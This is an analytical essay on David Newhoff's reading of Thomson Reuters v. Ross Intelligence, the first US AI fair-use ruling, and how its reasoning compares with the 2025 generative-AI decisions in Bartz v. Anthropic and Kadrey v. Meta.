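# David Newhoff on Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, the first AI fair-use ruling

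## What did Ross Intelligence do, and why did the judge reject its fair-use defence?

David Newhoff, who writes the copyright blog The Illusion of More, argues in posts such as *Public Knowledge Post on AI & Fair Use Misses the Mark* that AI companies should license the creative works they train on. The February 2025 decision in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* drew comment because it was the first US ruling on fair use in an AI copyright case, according to Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025).

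Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, one of the biggest legal research services, sued the start-up Ross Intelligence for using Westlaw's editorial summaries of court opinions to train a rival search tool. Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the federal trial court in Delaware, held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2025) that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 of those summaries and that fair use did not excuse it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Fair-Use Ruling Lays First Marker as OpenAI, Meta Cases Loom* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were relying on the same defence in their own cases. Music publishers suing Anthropic asked their court to consider the ruling less than 24 hours after it came out, according to the law firm Wolf Greenfield's *Fair Use in AI Copyright Litigation*.

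### Fair use and Westlaw's headnotes

Fair use is a defence in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. It matters once a copyright owner can show infringement, which takes a valid copyright, actual copying and substantial similarity between the two works. Under section 107 of the Copyright Act, courts then weigh four factors, case by case:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
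2. the nature of the work copied;
3. the amount copied, and how important a part of the work it was;
4. the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

The first and fourth fair-use factors matter most. Under the first, courts ask whether the use is transformative, meaning it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. The copier bears the burden of proof.

Nobody owns the text of an American judicial opinion, so Westlaw's copyright covers only what its editors add. Much of this material is headnotes, short summaries of single points of law that appear above an opinion. Each headnote has a number from the Key Number System, Westlaw's index of legal topics. Clicking a headnote takes a lawyer to the passage it summarises, and clicking its key number brings up a list of cases that make the same point, as Bibas explained in his first opinion in the case, *Thomson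 Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023).

*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the appeal judgment that upheld Bibas's ruling, describes detailed guidelines for Westlaw's editors. The editors try to keep each headnote under 800 characters and generally follow the court's own language, while adding enough context for a reader who does not have the opinion. Ross relied on this use of the court's language to argue that the closer a headnote keeps to the court's words, the less of it Thomson Reuters can own.

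### How Ross trained its tool

Three University of Toronto students founded Ross after entering an IBM competition in 2014. They wanted lawyers to be able to type a question in plain English and get back the passages of case law that answer it. Ross bought access to millions of opinions from a company called Casemaker, according to ROSS Intelligence's *Petition for Certification Under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b)* (2025), its request for an appeal. But it still needed examples to teach its software which passages answer which questions. Ross asked to license Westlaw's content for this, but Thomson Reuters refused because it does not let customers use Westlaw to build a competitor.

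Ross then turned to LegalEase Solutions, a legal research company that had access to Westlaw. LegalEase produced about 25,000 sets of legal questions and answers, which the parties call the Bulk Memos. Each paired one question with four to six passages quoted from judicial opinions, and the drafters graded every passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant. LegalEase gave the drafters a guide to writing questions from headnotes and warned them not to simply paste the headnotes in. Montgomery-Reeves recounts that the "great" passage was most often the one to which Westlaw had linked the headnote. The memos therefore carried over the Westlaw editors' matching of legal points to sources as well as their phrasing.

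The real questions and headnotes are under seal, so Bibas made up an example based on *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court's leading case on originality. In *Feist*, the Court explained that a work is original if its author created it independently and it has at least some minimal creativity. The invented headnote summarizes this in one sentence, and the invented memo question repeats that sentence nearly word for word as a question beginning with "Does". Thomson Reuters argued that the real questions were essentially headnotes with question marks. Ross admitted that the headnotes had influenced the questions but said that lawyers had drafted them.

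To train the tool, Ross turned each pair of question and answer into more than two dozen numerical "features" that measured similarities between the two texts. Machine-learning software combined these into hundreds of thousands of composite features and used the grades in the memos to adjust their weights, until the model could rank how well a passage answers a question. Ross said it had no further use for the text of the memos once it had the features. The finished tool took a user's question, searched the opinions from Casemaker and returned a list of passages, without showing the user any headnotes.

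They did see advertisements comparing Ross with Westlaw, at similar prices, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters's complaint is dated 6 May 2020. Ross says the lawsuit forced it to shut down.

### From a jury question to a ruling

Both sides asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, which a judge may grant only when no material fact is in genuine dispute. On 25 September 2023 Bibas largely denied both requests. He thought a jury would have to decide the whole fair-use question and whether the headnotes were original.

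Bibas had the most difficulty with the first factor. Ross's use was plainly commercial, but he thought it might still be transformative because of earlier cases on intermediate copying, in which a company copies material while building a product but the copied material does not appear in what users see. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade had copied Sega's software to find out what a game needed to run on Sega's console. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), Connectix had copied Sony's software to build a program that let people play Sony games on a personal computer. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted both as fair use. Bibas reasoned that these cases would support Ross if its AI had only studied language patterns in the headnotes to find quotations from opinions, but not if Ross had used the headnotes to replicate the creative drafting of Westlaw's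 editors. The parties disagreed about which description was true, so a jury would have to decide.

He saw similar disputes under the fourth factor. Ross's tool might be a substitute for Westlaw or a new kind of research platform with a different purpose. Ross also argued that Thomson Reuters would never sell its content as training data, so there was no such market to harm.

Bibas called off the trial four days before it was due to start on 26 August 2024, and invited the parties to file their motions again. He later wrote that he had studied the materials more closely and realised that his 2023 ruling "had not gone far enough". He began his new opinion, issued on 11 February 2025, by observing that "a wise man knows when he is wrong".

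One thing Bibas changed his mind about was originality. In 2023 he had asked how far a headnote overlapped with the opinion it accompanied. Now he compared the editor to a sculptor, who makes a protected work from uncopyrighted marble by choosing what to cut away. He reasoned that an editor who lifts one sentence from a long opinion has likewise chosen which words matter. On this view, even a headnote that quotes a court verbatim has the minimal "creative spark" that *Feist* requires. ROSS Intelligence objects that headnotes "parrot" judicial opinions and have no creativity of their own, and cites a 1998 decision in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, denied copyright to West's alterations to its case reports.

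The sculptor analogy is generous to Thomson Reuters, but Bibas was much more careful in counting infringements. He considered 2,830 headnotes. Ross's own expert had reported that the memo questions closely resembled these headnotes, and that the headnotes differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas compared each question with its headnote and opinion, and found that 2,243 headnotes had been infringed. In these cases, the question very closely tracked the headnote and the headnote did not track the opinion. In the others, a jury might reasonably conclude that LegalEase had worked from the opinion. He also rejected Ross's other defences, including the argument that a point of law can be put in so few ways that nobody should own the wording.

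A good deal remained for trial:

- whether the copyright in some of the 2,243 headnotes had expired;
- the rest of the 21,787 headnotes that Thomson Reuters accused Ross of copying;
- whether and how Ross had used the Key Number System, and 500 annotated opinions that LegalEase had also sent it;
- Ross's liability for LegalEase's conduct, including claims that Ross had induced LegalEase to break its contract with Westlaw by using a text-scraping bot and sharing passwords.

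### The four factors in the 2025 ruling

Bibas now held that he, not a jury, should decide fair use. He wrote that once he had decided the issue of actual copying, the remaining question was how the law applied to undisputed facts.

**Purpose and character.** Ross conceded that its use was commercial. To decide whether it was transformative, Bibas started from the Supreme Court's decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Under *Warhol*, this factor will probably weigh against a commercial use whose purpose is the same as the original's, or very similar, unless the copier has some other justification. Ross had used the headnotes to build a legal research tool that competed with Westlaw. With both tools, a lawyer asks about a point of law and gets back relevant cases.

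He accepted that the intermediate-copying cases made the question "much trickier", since no headnote reached Ross's users, but he now gave two reasons for setting those cases aside. First, they all concerned computer code, which almost always serves a functional purpose, whereas Ross had copied written prose. Second, the copying in them had been necessary. Accolade and Connectix could not access the unprotected workings of a console without copying the code that contained them, and in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Supreme Court likewise stressed that Google needed to copy certain code so that different programs could communicate. Ross did not need to copy the headnotes, because it could have written its own questions from judicial opinions, which are open to anyone.

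This disposed of the dispute that had seemed decisive in 2023. Bibas took it as given that Ross had turned the headnotes into numerical data about the relationships among legal words, which is close to Ross's own description, and Ross still lost. The outcome changed because he relied on different precedents and described the purpose more broadly. In 2023 he had declined to "overread" *Warhol* and preferred *Google* because it was a case about technology. In 2025 he followed *Warhol* and looked to the "broad purpose and character" of the use. A headnote guides a human reader to a passage, while a Bulk Memo teaches software to rank passages, so their purposes differ if described narrowly. But both serve legal research, and most of the first factor follows from describing the purpose that broadly.

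**The nature of the work** favoured Ross. The headnotes were original enough for copyright but involved less creativity than the work of a novelist or an artist starting from nothing. Bibas added that this factor rarely matters much.

Ross also won on the amount copied, though not on the argument it had pressed. It had stressed that it took very little, by its own figure 0.076% of more than 28 million headnotes. Bibas was not persuaded, because the Supreme Court had held that 300 words from President Ford's memoirs could be the heart of the book. He considered instead how much of the original the copier makes available to the public as a possible substitute. Ross made none of the headnotes available, since its users saw only passages from opinions.

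Bibas called the **effect on the market** the most important factor and decided it in Thomson Reuters's favour on two grounds. The first was market substitution, the harm to an owner when people use the new product instead of the original. Ross meant to compete with Westlaw by developing a substitute, and Bibas no longer thought a jury could find otherwise.

The second ground was the potential market for data to train legal AI tools. Thomson Reuters did not have to show that it had ever sold headnotes as training data or used them to train its own tools, because an effect on a potential market was enough. Ross had to prove that no such market existed or that its copying would not affect it, and it had not produced the facts to do so. The finding depended heavily on this burden of proof, and Bibas pointed to no licence sale that Thomson Reuters had lost. As evidence that such data has a price,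 Thomson Reuters had argued in 2023 that Ross paid LegalEase more than a million dollars for the Bulk Memos.

Ross also argued that the public gains from easier access to the law. Bibas replied that court opinions were already freely available and that the public has no right to Thomson Reuters's "parsing of the law". Ross could have created equivalent material itself, or paid LegalEase to do so, without infringing.

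Two factors favoured each side, so the outcome depended on their weights. The fourth counts for more than the others and the second for less. Bibas limited the holding to non-generative AI, which bears directly on the lawsuits against OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Generative AI produces new text, images or sound, and both parties agreed that Ross's tool was not generative because it only returned passages that judges had already written. Because the technology was changing so rapidly, Bibas told his readers that "only non-generative AI is before me today".

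## How did Newhoff read the ruling, and what limits did he see for generative AI?

Newhoff thought the ruling was promising for copyright owners, including those suing over generative AI. He explained why in *Reversal in Thomson Reuters Case May Bode Well For Copyright Owners*, posted on The Illusion of More soon after the decision. He thought AI companies might try to distinguish their products from Ross's tool because the judge had described it as "not generative", but that this would not necessarily help them.

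Newhoff writes as an advocate. According to the biography on his blog, The Illusion of More, he spent more than 20 years in creative services and corporate communications before turning to law and policy. He also wrote *Who Invented Oscar Wilde?* (2020), about a photograph that helped shape American copyright (Lost in the Stacks, 2021). He started the blog in 2012 and had written about 1,000 articles by 2024, when he restated its founding premises in *Small-Batch Micro-Blog*, including that "Big Tech's assault on copyright rights" was a disinformation campaign.

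### What the ruling offered other plaintiffs

Newhoff first noted that Thomson Reuters won because of two of the four fair-use factors, purpose and market effect, even though Ross won the other two, the nature of the work and the amount copied. The plaintiffs suing generative AI companies own pictures, songs and books, which are more creative than headnotes, and they say developers copied these works whole. Newhoff wrote that the two factors Thomson Reuters lost "will surely go to plaintiffs" in those cases, which would leave developers to rely on purpose and market effect alone.

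This argument is convincing for the nature of the work but less so for the amount copied, which Bibas judged by how much reached the public. By that test, a company that trains its model on a million whole novels could also win on this factor, if the model never reproduces them. Newhoff himself accepted in *Music Making Gen AI*, a summer 2024 post, that a transformative purpose might excuse copying whole works.

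Newhoff saw a possible opening for AI companies on the question of purpose. He recognised that Midjourney, which generates images, or Udio, which generates music, could cite the judge's remark about non-generative AI to argue that a product that makes something new is transformative. But he noted that several of the strongest lawsuits include evidence of AI models "spitting back" copies of the works they trained on. He also thought the record labels suing Udio and its competitor Suno had a strong argument that AI-made music serves the same purpose as the recordings used to train the model.

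Plaintiffs with evidence of copied output would have a stronger case than Thomson Reuters did, but many have no such evidence. The labels' argument about purpose could help more plaintiffs if judges describe purpose as broadly as Bibas did.

Newhoff reasoned that a use with the same purpose as the original will often also replace it in the market. He was most interested in why Bibas no longer wanted to leave market harm to a jury. The judge had earlier been unsure whether Thomson Reuters would ever sell training data, and whether the public gains more from protecting a creator or a copier. Newhoff recognized both doubts as fair-use arguments that courts had generally rejected in recent high-profile cases. The argument that the owner is not yet in the copier's market ignores markets the owner could still enter, and the argument that innovation serves the public is too broad. Newhoff allowed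 one exception on public benefit, *Google v. Oracle*, but dismissed it as "an outlier for several reasons", which he did not list.

The finding about a potential market for training data applies most easily to generative AI, because it does not depend on what the model produces. A novelist can say she might have licensed her books for training, just as Thomson Reuters might have licensed its headnotes. Newhoff had already made a similar argument in the music post, where he counted Udio's failure to license recordings as a potential market harm in itself. But he did not consider that a richer defendant might meet the burden of proof that Ross did not.

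He concluded that general claims about innovation and benefits to society would have "slippery footing" in court. He had long distrusted such claims. In *The Copyright War Was Never Just About Copyright*, another post from February 2025, he wrote that warnings against stifling innovation serve to make the technology industry's plans look inevitable. The ruling supports him only in part, because one of Bibas's reasons for rejecting Ross's appeal to the public interest was that court opinions are free to read, which isn't true of most novels and songs.

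Newhoff also did not quote the sentence that limits the ruling to non-generative AI or discuss the intermediate-copying cases in the ruling, though both matter a great deal to AI companies. Developers who say their models learn from works without reproducing them have good reason to cite those cases.

### The argument from authorship

Newhoff's objection to AI training, which he set out in February 2023 in *Why Machine Training AI with Protected Works is Not Fair Use*, goes much further than Bibas's ruling. The US Constitution provides for copyright to promote progress, which Newhoff takes to mean new authorship. Fair use serves the same goal by letting later authors draw on earlier ones. But US law recognises only humans as authors, so in his view a model that produces books or pictures with little human direction adds no authorship and may reduce the number of people who can make a living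 from authorship. He therefore concluded that fair use cannot cover copying that replaces authors.

Newhoff expected AI companies to respond by citing *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Google Books case. Google had scanned millions of whole books to build a search tool that shows short snippets, and the Second Circuit held that this was fair use. Newhoff, who uses the tool himself, replied that it helps human authors do research. In *The Generative AI Fair Use Defense Under Google Books*, from late 2023, he added that Google's tool gives people information about the books it copied, whereas AI training informs only the machine. For example, he said, a generative model learns to make Renaissance-style images but does not teach its user about Renaissance painting. He admitted in a footnote that this was an oversimplification, and it is quite a large one because people do ask chatbots about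 painting.

Newhoff thought fair use might cover some generative products. In 2023 he contrasted an imaginary "AI Alpha", which creates mostly without human direction, with "AI Beta", which helps a person create. He thought Beta might have a good fair-use defence but Alpha should not. By the end of that year he thought it was too early to know whether a particular product would promote authorship or replace it, and he expected judges to decide the pending cases before enough facts were known.

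Ross's tool does not fit neatly into this scheme. As a research tool, it is more like Google Books than a music generator. But Google's users learned about the books Google had copied, while Ross's users learned nothing about Westlaw's headnotes. Judging from his earlier posts, Newhoff could still have argued that if even a research tool can fail the fair-use test, a machine that replaces authors should fail it more easily. In his post on the ruling, he discussed only the four factors and did not mention authorship.

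### How much depends on copied output?

Newhoff's *Recent AI Copyright Lawsuits Are About More than Compensation for Authors* compared the pending lawsuits in January 2024. He called the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft arguably the strongest yet, because the newspaper could show its articles side by side with nearly identical text from ChatGPT. He thought this proved that the AI had reproduced the articles, which supports the infringement claim, and suggested that people could use ChatGPT in place of the Times, which counts against fair use. He cited a Second Circuit decision about TVEyes, a news service that gave its customers segments of Fox News programmes. The court found the service slightly transformative but rejected its fair-use defence because it made so much of Fox's material available.

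Nicholas Basbanes and Nicholas Gage, two nonfiction authors who sued the same companies that month, had no such side-by-side evidence, and neither did the plaintiffs in some of the other class actions. Newhoff called these "the real nail-biter cases". He thought the authors' cause was just but that they would find it harder to prove infringement. He considered it an open question whether training violates an author's exclusive right to reproduce a work. In 2023 he had conceded that a court might find no reproduction at all if training breaks works up into data quickly enough.

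In *Ross*, Thomson Reuters won without showing that a single headnote had reached Ross's users, because the infringing copies were in the training material. That should encourage authors who have no evidence from a model's output, and it arguably helps them more than Newhoff recognised, since he continued to cite the lawsuits that do have such evidence. The encouragement is limited, though, because Thomson Reuters could compare each memo question with the headnote it came from.

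Newhoff doubted that copyright law could do much about AI output. In *Generative AI is a lot Like a Video Tape Recorder, No?*, also from late 2023, he wrote that it was reasonable to expect most outputs not to infringe. Copyright allows many similar works to coexist and does not forbid independently creating a work that resembles an existing one. He also predicted that generative AI would make it harder to prove that one work copies another. If he is right, creators who want to be paid will have to win mainly on claims about how AI models are trained.

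### Is AI output lawful competition?

In December 2023 Newhoff took issue with three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Matthew Sag and Christopher Sprigman. The Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for competition and consumer protection, had suggested that training AI on creators' work without consent, or selling the output of such an AI, might be unfair competition. The professors objected mainly to the idea that training could be unlawful because it reduces the value of a creator's work. They wrote that competition always reduces what producers can earn, for novels and paintings as much as for cars and groceries. In their view, AIs are "lawful competition for the works on which they are trained" if their outputs are not substantially similar to any of those works.

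Newhoff quoted this passage in *Things We Don't Need* and rejected the comparison with ordinary goods. Publishers compete with one another to some extent, he wrote, but authors do not compete as other businesses do. No novelist wants every reader's undivided attention, and artists do best in a market with many other artists. He also pointed out that the New York Times and a group of music publishers had compelling evidence of outputs substantially similar to their works.

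The evidence from those lawsuits does not refute the professors' claim, which was limited to outputs that are not similar. Newhoff also accused them of being eager to see human authors displaced, but in the passage he quoted they said the competition was lawful, not that it was desirable. His description of authors creates a problem for his own side, because if one novel does not compete with another in the ordinary sense, it is harder to argue that a machine-written novel substitutes for any particular book. Newhoff worries that AI will shrink the market for human work as a whole. He conceded in January 2024 that copyright law was "not quite designed" to deal with the full extent of that threat.

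He took the professors' point more seriously the following summer, when he considered how Udio might defend itself. Udio could argue that its songs no more substitute for the recordings it trained on than a Beyoncé song substitutes for a Taylor Swift song. Newhoff called this "a tricky moment for copyright". He answered that Udio's product as a whole substitutes for human authorship, even if no single output copies a particular recording.

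Both sides agree on which factors matter most. Samuelson told Lawfare that these are generally the purpose of the use and its effect on the market, and that substitution is the main concern in copyright. She added that a transformative use is less likely to reduce demand for the original. Sag's main argument, made in Senate testimony in July 2023, is that training generative AI is usually fair use because it is "non-expressive", like the copying behind search engines and plagiarism detectors (Sag, 2023).

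The *Ross* decision is awkward for the professors because Ross's output was not similar to the headnotes either. Bibas still counted Ross's competition against it, so a company cannot excuse its copying just by showing that its output infringes nothing. But Ross was trying to replace the service it had copied from, and Udio's relationship to any one recording is much less direct, so the ruling does not settle whether Udio's songs are lawful competition. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, called the technology in the case "a decidedly niche application".

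### What he expected and what he wanted

Newhoff wanted judges to reject the fair-use defence outright for AI products that replace human authors. He repeated this in the 2024 music post, writing that the Second Circuit should bar the defence for any use that substitutes for human authorship. But he assumed that judges would decide the first cases by working through the usual factors, and that after one or two wins for plaintiffs, many of the other cases would settle because they raise the same legal questions. Bibas did use those factors, but he ruled without the trial that Newhoff had expected.

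Newhoff was more cautious in predicting how particular cases would end than in saying how they should end. In January 2024 he doubted that a court would find fair use in the New York Times case and thought a large licensing deal was the likely result. In early February 2025, shortly before the ruling in *Ross*, he wrote in a post about the US Copyright Office that most unlicensed training on protected works "should be held to be mass copyright infringement". Even after Bibas ruled, he claimed only that the decision "may be predictive" of other cases.

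Newhoff opposed having Congress rewrite fair use, even in favour of copyright owners. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, suggested that Congress clarify that using publishers' content for AI is not fair use. Newhoff argued in *“Fair Use” is Not a Great Business Plan* that a blanket rule would be unjust to a developer whose own facts favoured fair use. If the New York Times lost, he thought publishers would do better to seek a new section of the Copyright Act written for the new kind of harm. He had no sympathy for investors whose bet on fair use failed ("that's tough noogies for them"), and wrote that anyone who builds a business on a fair-use defence should expect to be sued.

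## Does the ruling's reasoning carry over to generative AI?

Most of the Ross ruling's reasoning did not carry over to the first two rulings on generative AI. In June 2025, two federal judges in California held that training on copyrighted books was fair use on the facts before them. Both rejected the argument, which had helped Thomson Reuters, that lost licence fees for training data count as market harm.

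Critics of *Ross* had already attacked that step in Bibas's reasoning, along with his findings on transformative use and intermediate copying. They included Sag and the Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that speaks for authors who want their work to reach a wide public. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, defended the ruling.

### Was the use transformative if no headnote reached users?

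Sag called Bibas's answer "puzzling" because the judge had accepted that Ross's tool showed users only court opinions. Bibas also did not discuss Google Books or two similar cases in which courts had found fair use, one about a digital library that let scholars search scanned books and the other about software that checks student essays for plagiarism. Sag saw no obvious way to distinguish Ross's training from the uses in those cases. He thought Bibas had confused the first factor with the fourth, and that the real difference, if any, was that Ross had used Westlaw's product to build a direct competitor.

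Authors Alliance's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* added that Bibas was inconsistent. Under the third factor he counted only what Ross showed the public, but under the first he counted copies that the public never saw.

In *First of Its Kind Decision Finds AI Training Is Not Fair Use* (February 2025), the Copyright Alliance replied that *Warhol* supported Bibas on the question of purpose, since Ross's tool did the same job as Westlaw. But it thought his analysis of the third factor should have concentrated on whether Ross took the heart of the work. Both organisations therefore saw a weakness in that analysis, but would have corrected it in opposite directions.

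Sag's charge of confusion is a little harsh, because the Supreme Court itself linked the two factors in *Warhol*. The first concerns whether two works have purposes that could substitute for each other, and the fourth concerns whether one work replaces the other or might do so. But if direct competition explains why Ross's use was not transformative, a developer that does not compete with the copyright owner can easily distinguish the case. Sag suggested for this reason that the decision might even help defendants such as OpenAI.

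### Does intermediate copying excuse only software?

Bibas had set aside the intermediate-copying cases because they involved computer code and the copying was necessary. The Authors Alliance answered the point about code by citing *Sundeman v. Seajay Society* (1998), which didn't involve software. A society had copied an entire unpublished manuscript so that a scholar could study it, and the scholar then wrote about it using only short quotations. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, found fair use.

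Sag objected that whether copying is necessary depends on how broadly one states the goal. Google needed Oracle's code to make its phones familiar to Java programmers, but other companies sold phones without offering that familiarity.

The Copyright Alliance defended both distinctions for much the same reasons as Bibas, and thought the copying was just as unnecessary in almost all the generative AI cases.

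*Sundeman* makes a rule limited to software hard to defend. A better reason for ruling against Ross is that it didn't need to copy, because it could have written its own questions. That reason applies less clearly to generative AI, because developers of language models want enormous quantities of good prose, and there may be no free equivalent.

### Do lost training fees count as harm?

The Authors Alliance considered this part of the ruling circular. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible fee, so if every such fee counted as harm, the owner could always claim a lost market. The group argued that courts should count only markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, and should require concrete evidence of them. It also feared that compulsory licensing would leave AI training to companies as rich as Microsoft and Meta.

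The Copyright Alliance agreed with Bibas that the market was "obvious", because more and more copyright owners were selling training licences to AI companies. Those deals show that the market exists, but not that the law entitles owners to the money, since a company might buy a licence to avoid a lawsuit it thinks it would win.

### From Ross's tool to a chatbot

The fair-use analysis depends heavily on the facts. Ross's tool returns passages from court opinions and competes with Westlaw. On those facts, Thomson Reuters wins on purpose and market effect, and Ross wins on the other two factors.

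If the tool writes a new legal memo instead of returning passages, the first factor is the most affected, because the developer can now argue that drafting is a different purpose from finding cases. A judge who describes purpose as broadly as Bibas did might reply that lawyers use both products for legal research. The fourth factor hardly changes, since a tool that writes memos could take even more customers from Westlaw. The developer's position on the third factor becomes weaker, because the tool might reproduce a headnote.

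If the developer had copied novels instead of headnotes and its tool wrote fiction, the second factor (the nature of the copied work) would shift in favor of the copyright owners, though it seldom decides a case. The developer could still win the third factor (the amount used) if users never saw the copied books.

Finally, suppose the developer doesn't compete directly with the novelists but sells a general assistant that edits emails, explains tax forms and occasionally writes a story. The June cases were about products like this. The difference affects both factors that Ross lost. The assistant's purpose looks different from a novel's even when described broadly, and few people will use it in place of any particular book. To win the fourth factor, the novelists would have to show some other harm, such as lost training fees or competition from large amounts of machine-made fiction.

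### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for copying their novels and non-fiction. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in his *Order on Fair Use* that training was transformative, "spectacularly so", and compared the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer. He assumed in the authors' favour that the model had memorised their books almost verbatim, but this did not matter to him because Anthropic's filters kept infringing text from users, and the authors did not allege otherwise. If they had, he wrote, they "would have a different case".

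The authors cited *Ross* to argue that a computer may not do what a human reader does. Alsup responded in one paragraph, pointing out that Bibas had twice described Ross's AI as not generative, and that Ross had used a system for finding court opinions to train a competing one. He thought a better comparison would be an AI that learns from opinions, briefs and law review articles to produce "fresh legal writing".

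That comparison changes the output and also removes the competition with Westlaw, since briefs and articles are not rival research services. It leaves open what Alsup would have said about a memo-writing tool built from Westlaw's headnotes to compete with Westlaw.

Alsup also applied a looser test of necessity than Bibas. He accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books, for instance by paying staff to write good examples. Bibas had counted a similar alternative against Ross. But Alsup asked only whether the copying was "reasonably necessary", and training a model requires billions of words. He therefore found that the third factor favored Anthropic, although it had copied whole books. He found that the second factor favored the authors.

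On market harm, the authors argued that Claude would lead to an explosion of competing works. Alsup assumed it would, but replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same. He also assumed that a market for training licences could develop, but held that the Copyright Act did not entitle the authors to it. Bibas had treated the loss of a potential market as harm, whereas Alsup first asked whether the owner had a right to control the use.

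Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* objected that people do not read only in order to write, and that Alsup had ignored the commercial nature of the training. The second criticism is fair, because Alsup considered Anthropic's commercial status when he discussed its scanning of books but not when he discussed training.

Anthropic won only in part. It had downloaded more than seven million pirated books for a permanent research library, and kept even those it decided not to use for training. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Alsup judged each of these uses separately from training. He found the scanning fair because each digital file replaced a paper copy Anthropic had bought. The pirated library failed on all four factors, since the downloads displaced sales "copy for copy".

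Anthropic had relied on *Sega* and *Connectix* to argue that a fair final use excuses the copies made along the way. Alsup read both cases more narrowly, writing that the companies had started from purchased copies and made further copies only to work out how to make their products compatible. He ordered a trial over the pirated books, but the case settled for $1.5 billion, the largest settlement in US copyright history according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits.

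### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria, his colleague on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, also ruled for an AI company in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors, mostly well-known novelists, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from "shadow libraries", websites that offer free downloads regardless of copyright. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences before it abandoned negotiations.

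Chhabria agreed that the use was highly transformative. He reasoned that people read the authors' books for entertainment or education, while Llama can translate a passage, edit an email or write code. He drew on both *Warhol* and *Google v. Oracle*, whereas Bibas had shifted his emphasis from one to the other.

Some copyright advocates define transformative use more strictly. Copyhype (2025) argued that month that such a use must relate back to the original work. The authors suing Meta similarly argued that Llama did not comment on their books as a critic or parodist would. Chhabria answered that purposes other than criticism and commentary can also justify copying.

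He disagreed sharply with Alsup about the market. He thought the fourth factor matters most, and that generative AI can cause market dilution, in which a flood of machine-made works harms the market for human ones even if no output copies them. He thought a model trained on biographies would probably not hurt Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, but would hurt lesser-known lives of Lyndon Johnson. He thought typical romance and spy novels were also at risk. He was less sure about memoirs, because people read them for who wrote them. He called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren "inapt", since one person with an AI model can produce countless books with very little effort.

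Chhabria expected this argument to win many cases, but the authors suing Meta had barely made it. They argued mainly that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that Meta had deprived them of fees for training on those books. He called both arguments "clear losers". Even when Meta's expert tried to extract the authors' text, no model produced more than 50 words and punctuation marks of it. He also agreed with Alsup that the authors had no right to the market for training fees.

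Meta therefore won, though Chhabria stressed that his decision bound only these thirteen authors and did not mean that Meta's training was lawful. Alsup had treated the downloads as a separate wrong, but Chhabria declined to do so because Meta's ultimate purpose was training. The authors' claim that Meta had shared pirated books with other users while downloading them was still undecided.

Chhabria's remarks on dilution are dicta, meaning they did not decide the case and do not bind other courts, as the law firm Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025) noted. The idea came largely from him. He had asked about it repeatedly at the hearing, according to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025).

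Mass Law Blog complained that dilution brings back the circular argument about unpaid licence fees, and suggested that statutory collective licensing might work better. The complaint seems misplaced, because dilution is about lost book sales. Causation is a more serious difficulty, because a model could flood the market with spy novels whether or not its developer had copied a particular author's books. That author may therefore struggle to show that the copying caused the harm.

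### Newhoff's response

Newhoff responded to *Bartz* on 26 June with *Not So Fast*, about "oddities" in Alsup's opinion. He much preferred Chhabria's opinion. In *The Courts Should Embrace the Novelty of Generative AI in Copyright Law*, posted on The Illusion of More on 7 July 2025, he welcomed market dilution as recognition that AI can harm authorship even where it doesn't harm a particular work. The Copyright Office had quoted his comments in its discussion of the idea. He admitted that the industry's objection had "some merit under traditional fair use analysis", because the fourth factor usually concerns the works in the lawsuit.

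Using the idea of market dilution, Chhabria was willing to consider harm to human authors as a group within the four fair-use factors. *Ross* had not offered Newhoff this, because it was a case of ordinary market substitution.

The June rulings went against Newhoff on the question of purpose. He had doubted in February that the words "not generative" would necessarily help AI companies, but Alsup relied on them to distinguish *Ross*. Newhoff called both judges' findings of transformative use "tautological". He also thought Chhabria contradicted himself, because if AI-made books compete with human ones by entertaining and informing, they cannot have a different purpose. This is a good argument about a model that writes novels, but it is weaker against Llama, which does many other things. A product with a different overall purpose can still damage a market through some of its uses.

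The rulings also rejected, at least in these two cases, the claim to a training-data market that other plaintiffs could have based on *Ross*. Newhoff quoted Keith Kupferschmid, the Copyright Alliance's chief executive, who argued that the circularity objection applies only to hypothetical markets and that this one already exists. Newhoff added that the precedent Chhabria cited, *Tresona v. Burbank High School*, concerned an educational use of small amounts of music. He read it as denying owners a licensing market only where the use is transformative. On that reading, authors have to win the first factor before they can claim lost fees, so the lost-fees argument gives them little independent help.

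Newhoff's February prediction about the other two factors was half right in *Bartz*, where the authors won on the nature of their books but lost on the amount copied. Newhoff also distrusts broad appeals to innovation, and Chhabria similarly called it "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse copyright rulings would stop AI development. Both judges gave great weight to the lack of copied output, which supports Newhoff's view that plaintiffs with evidence of copied output are in a stronger position.

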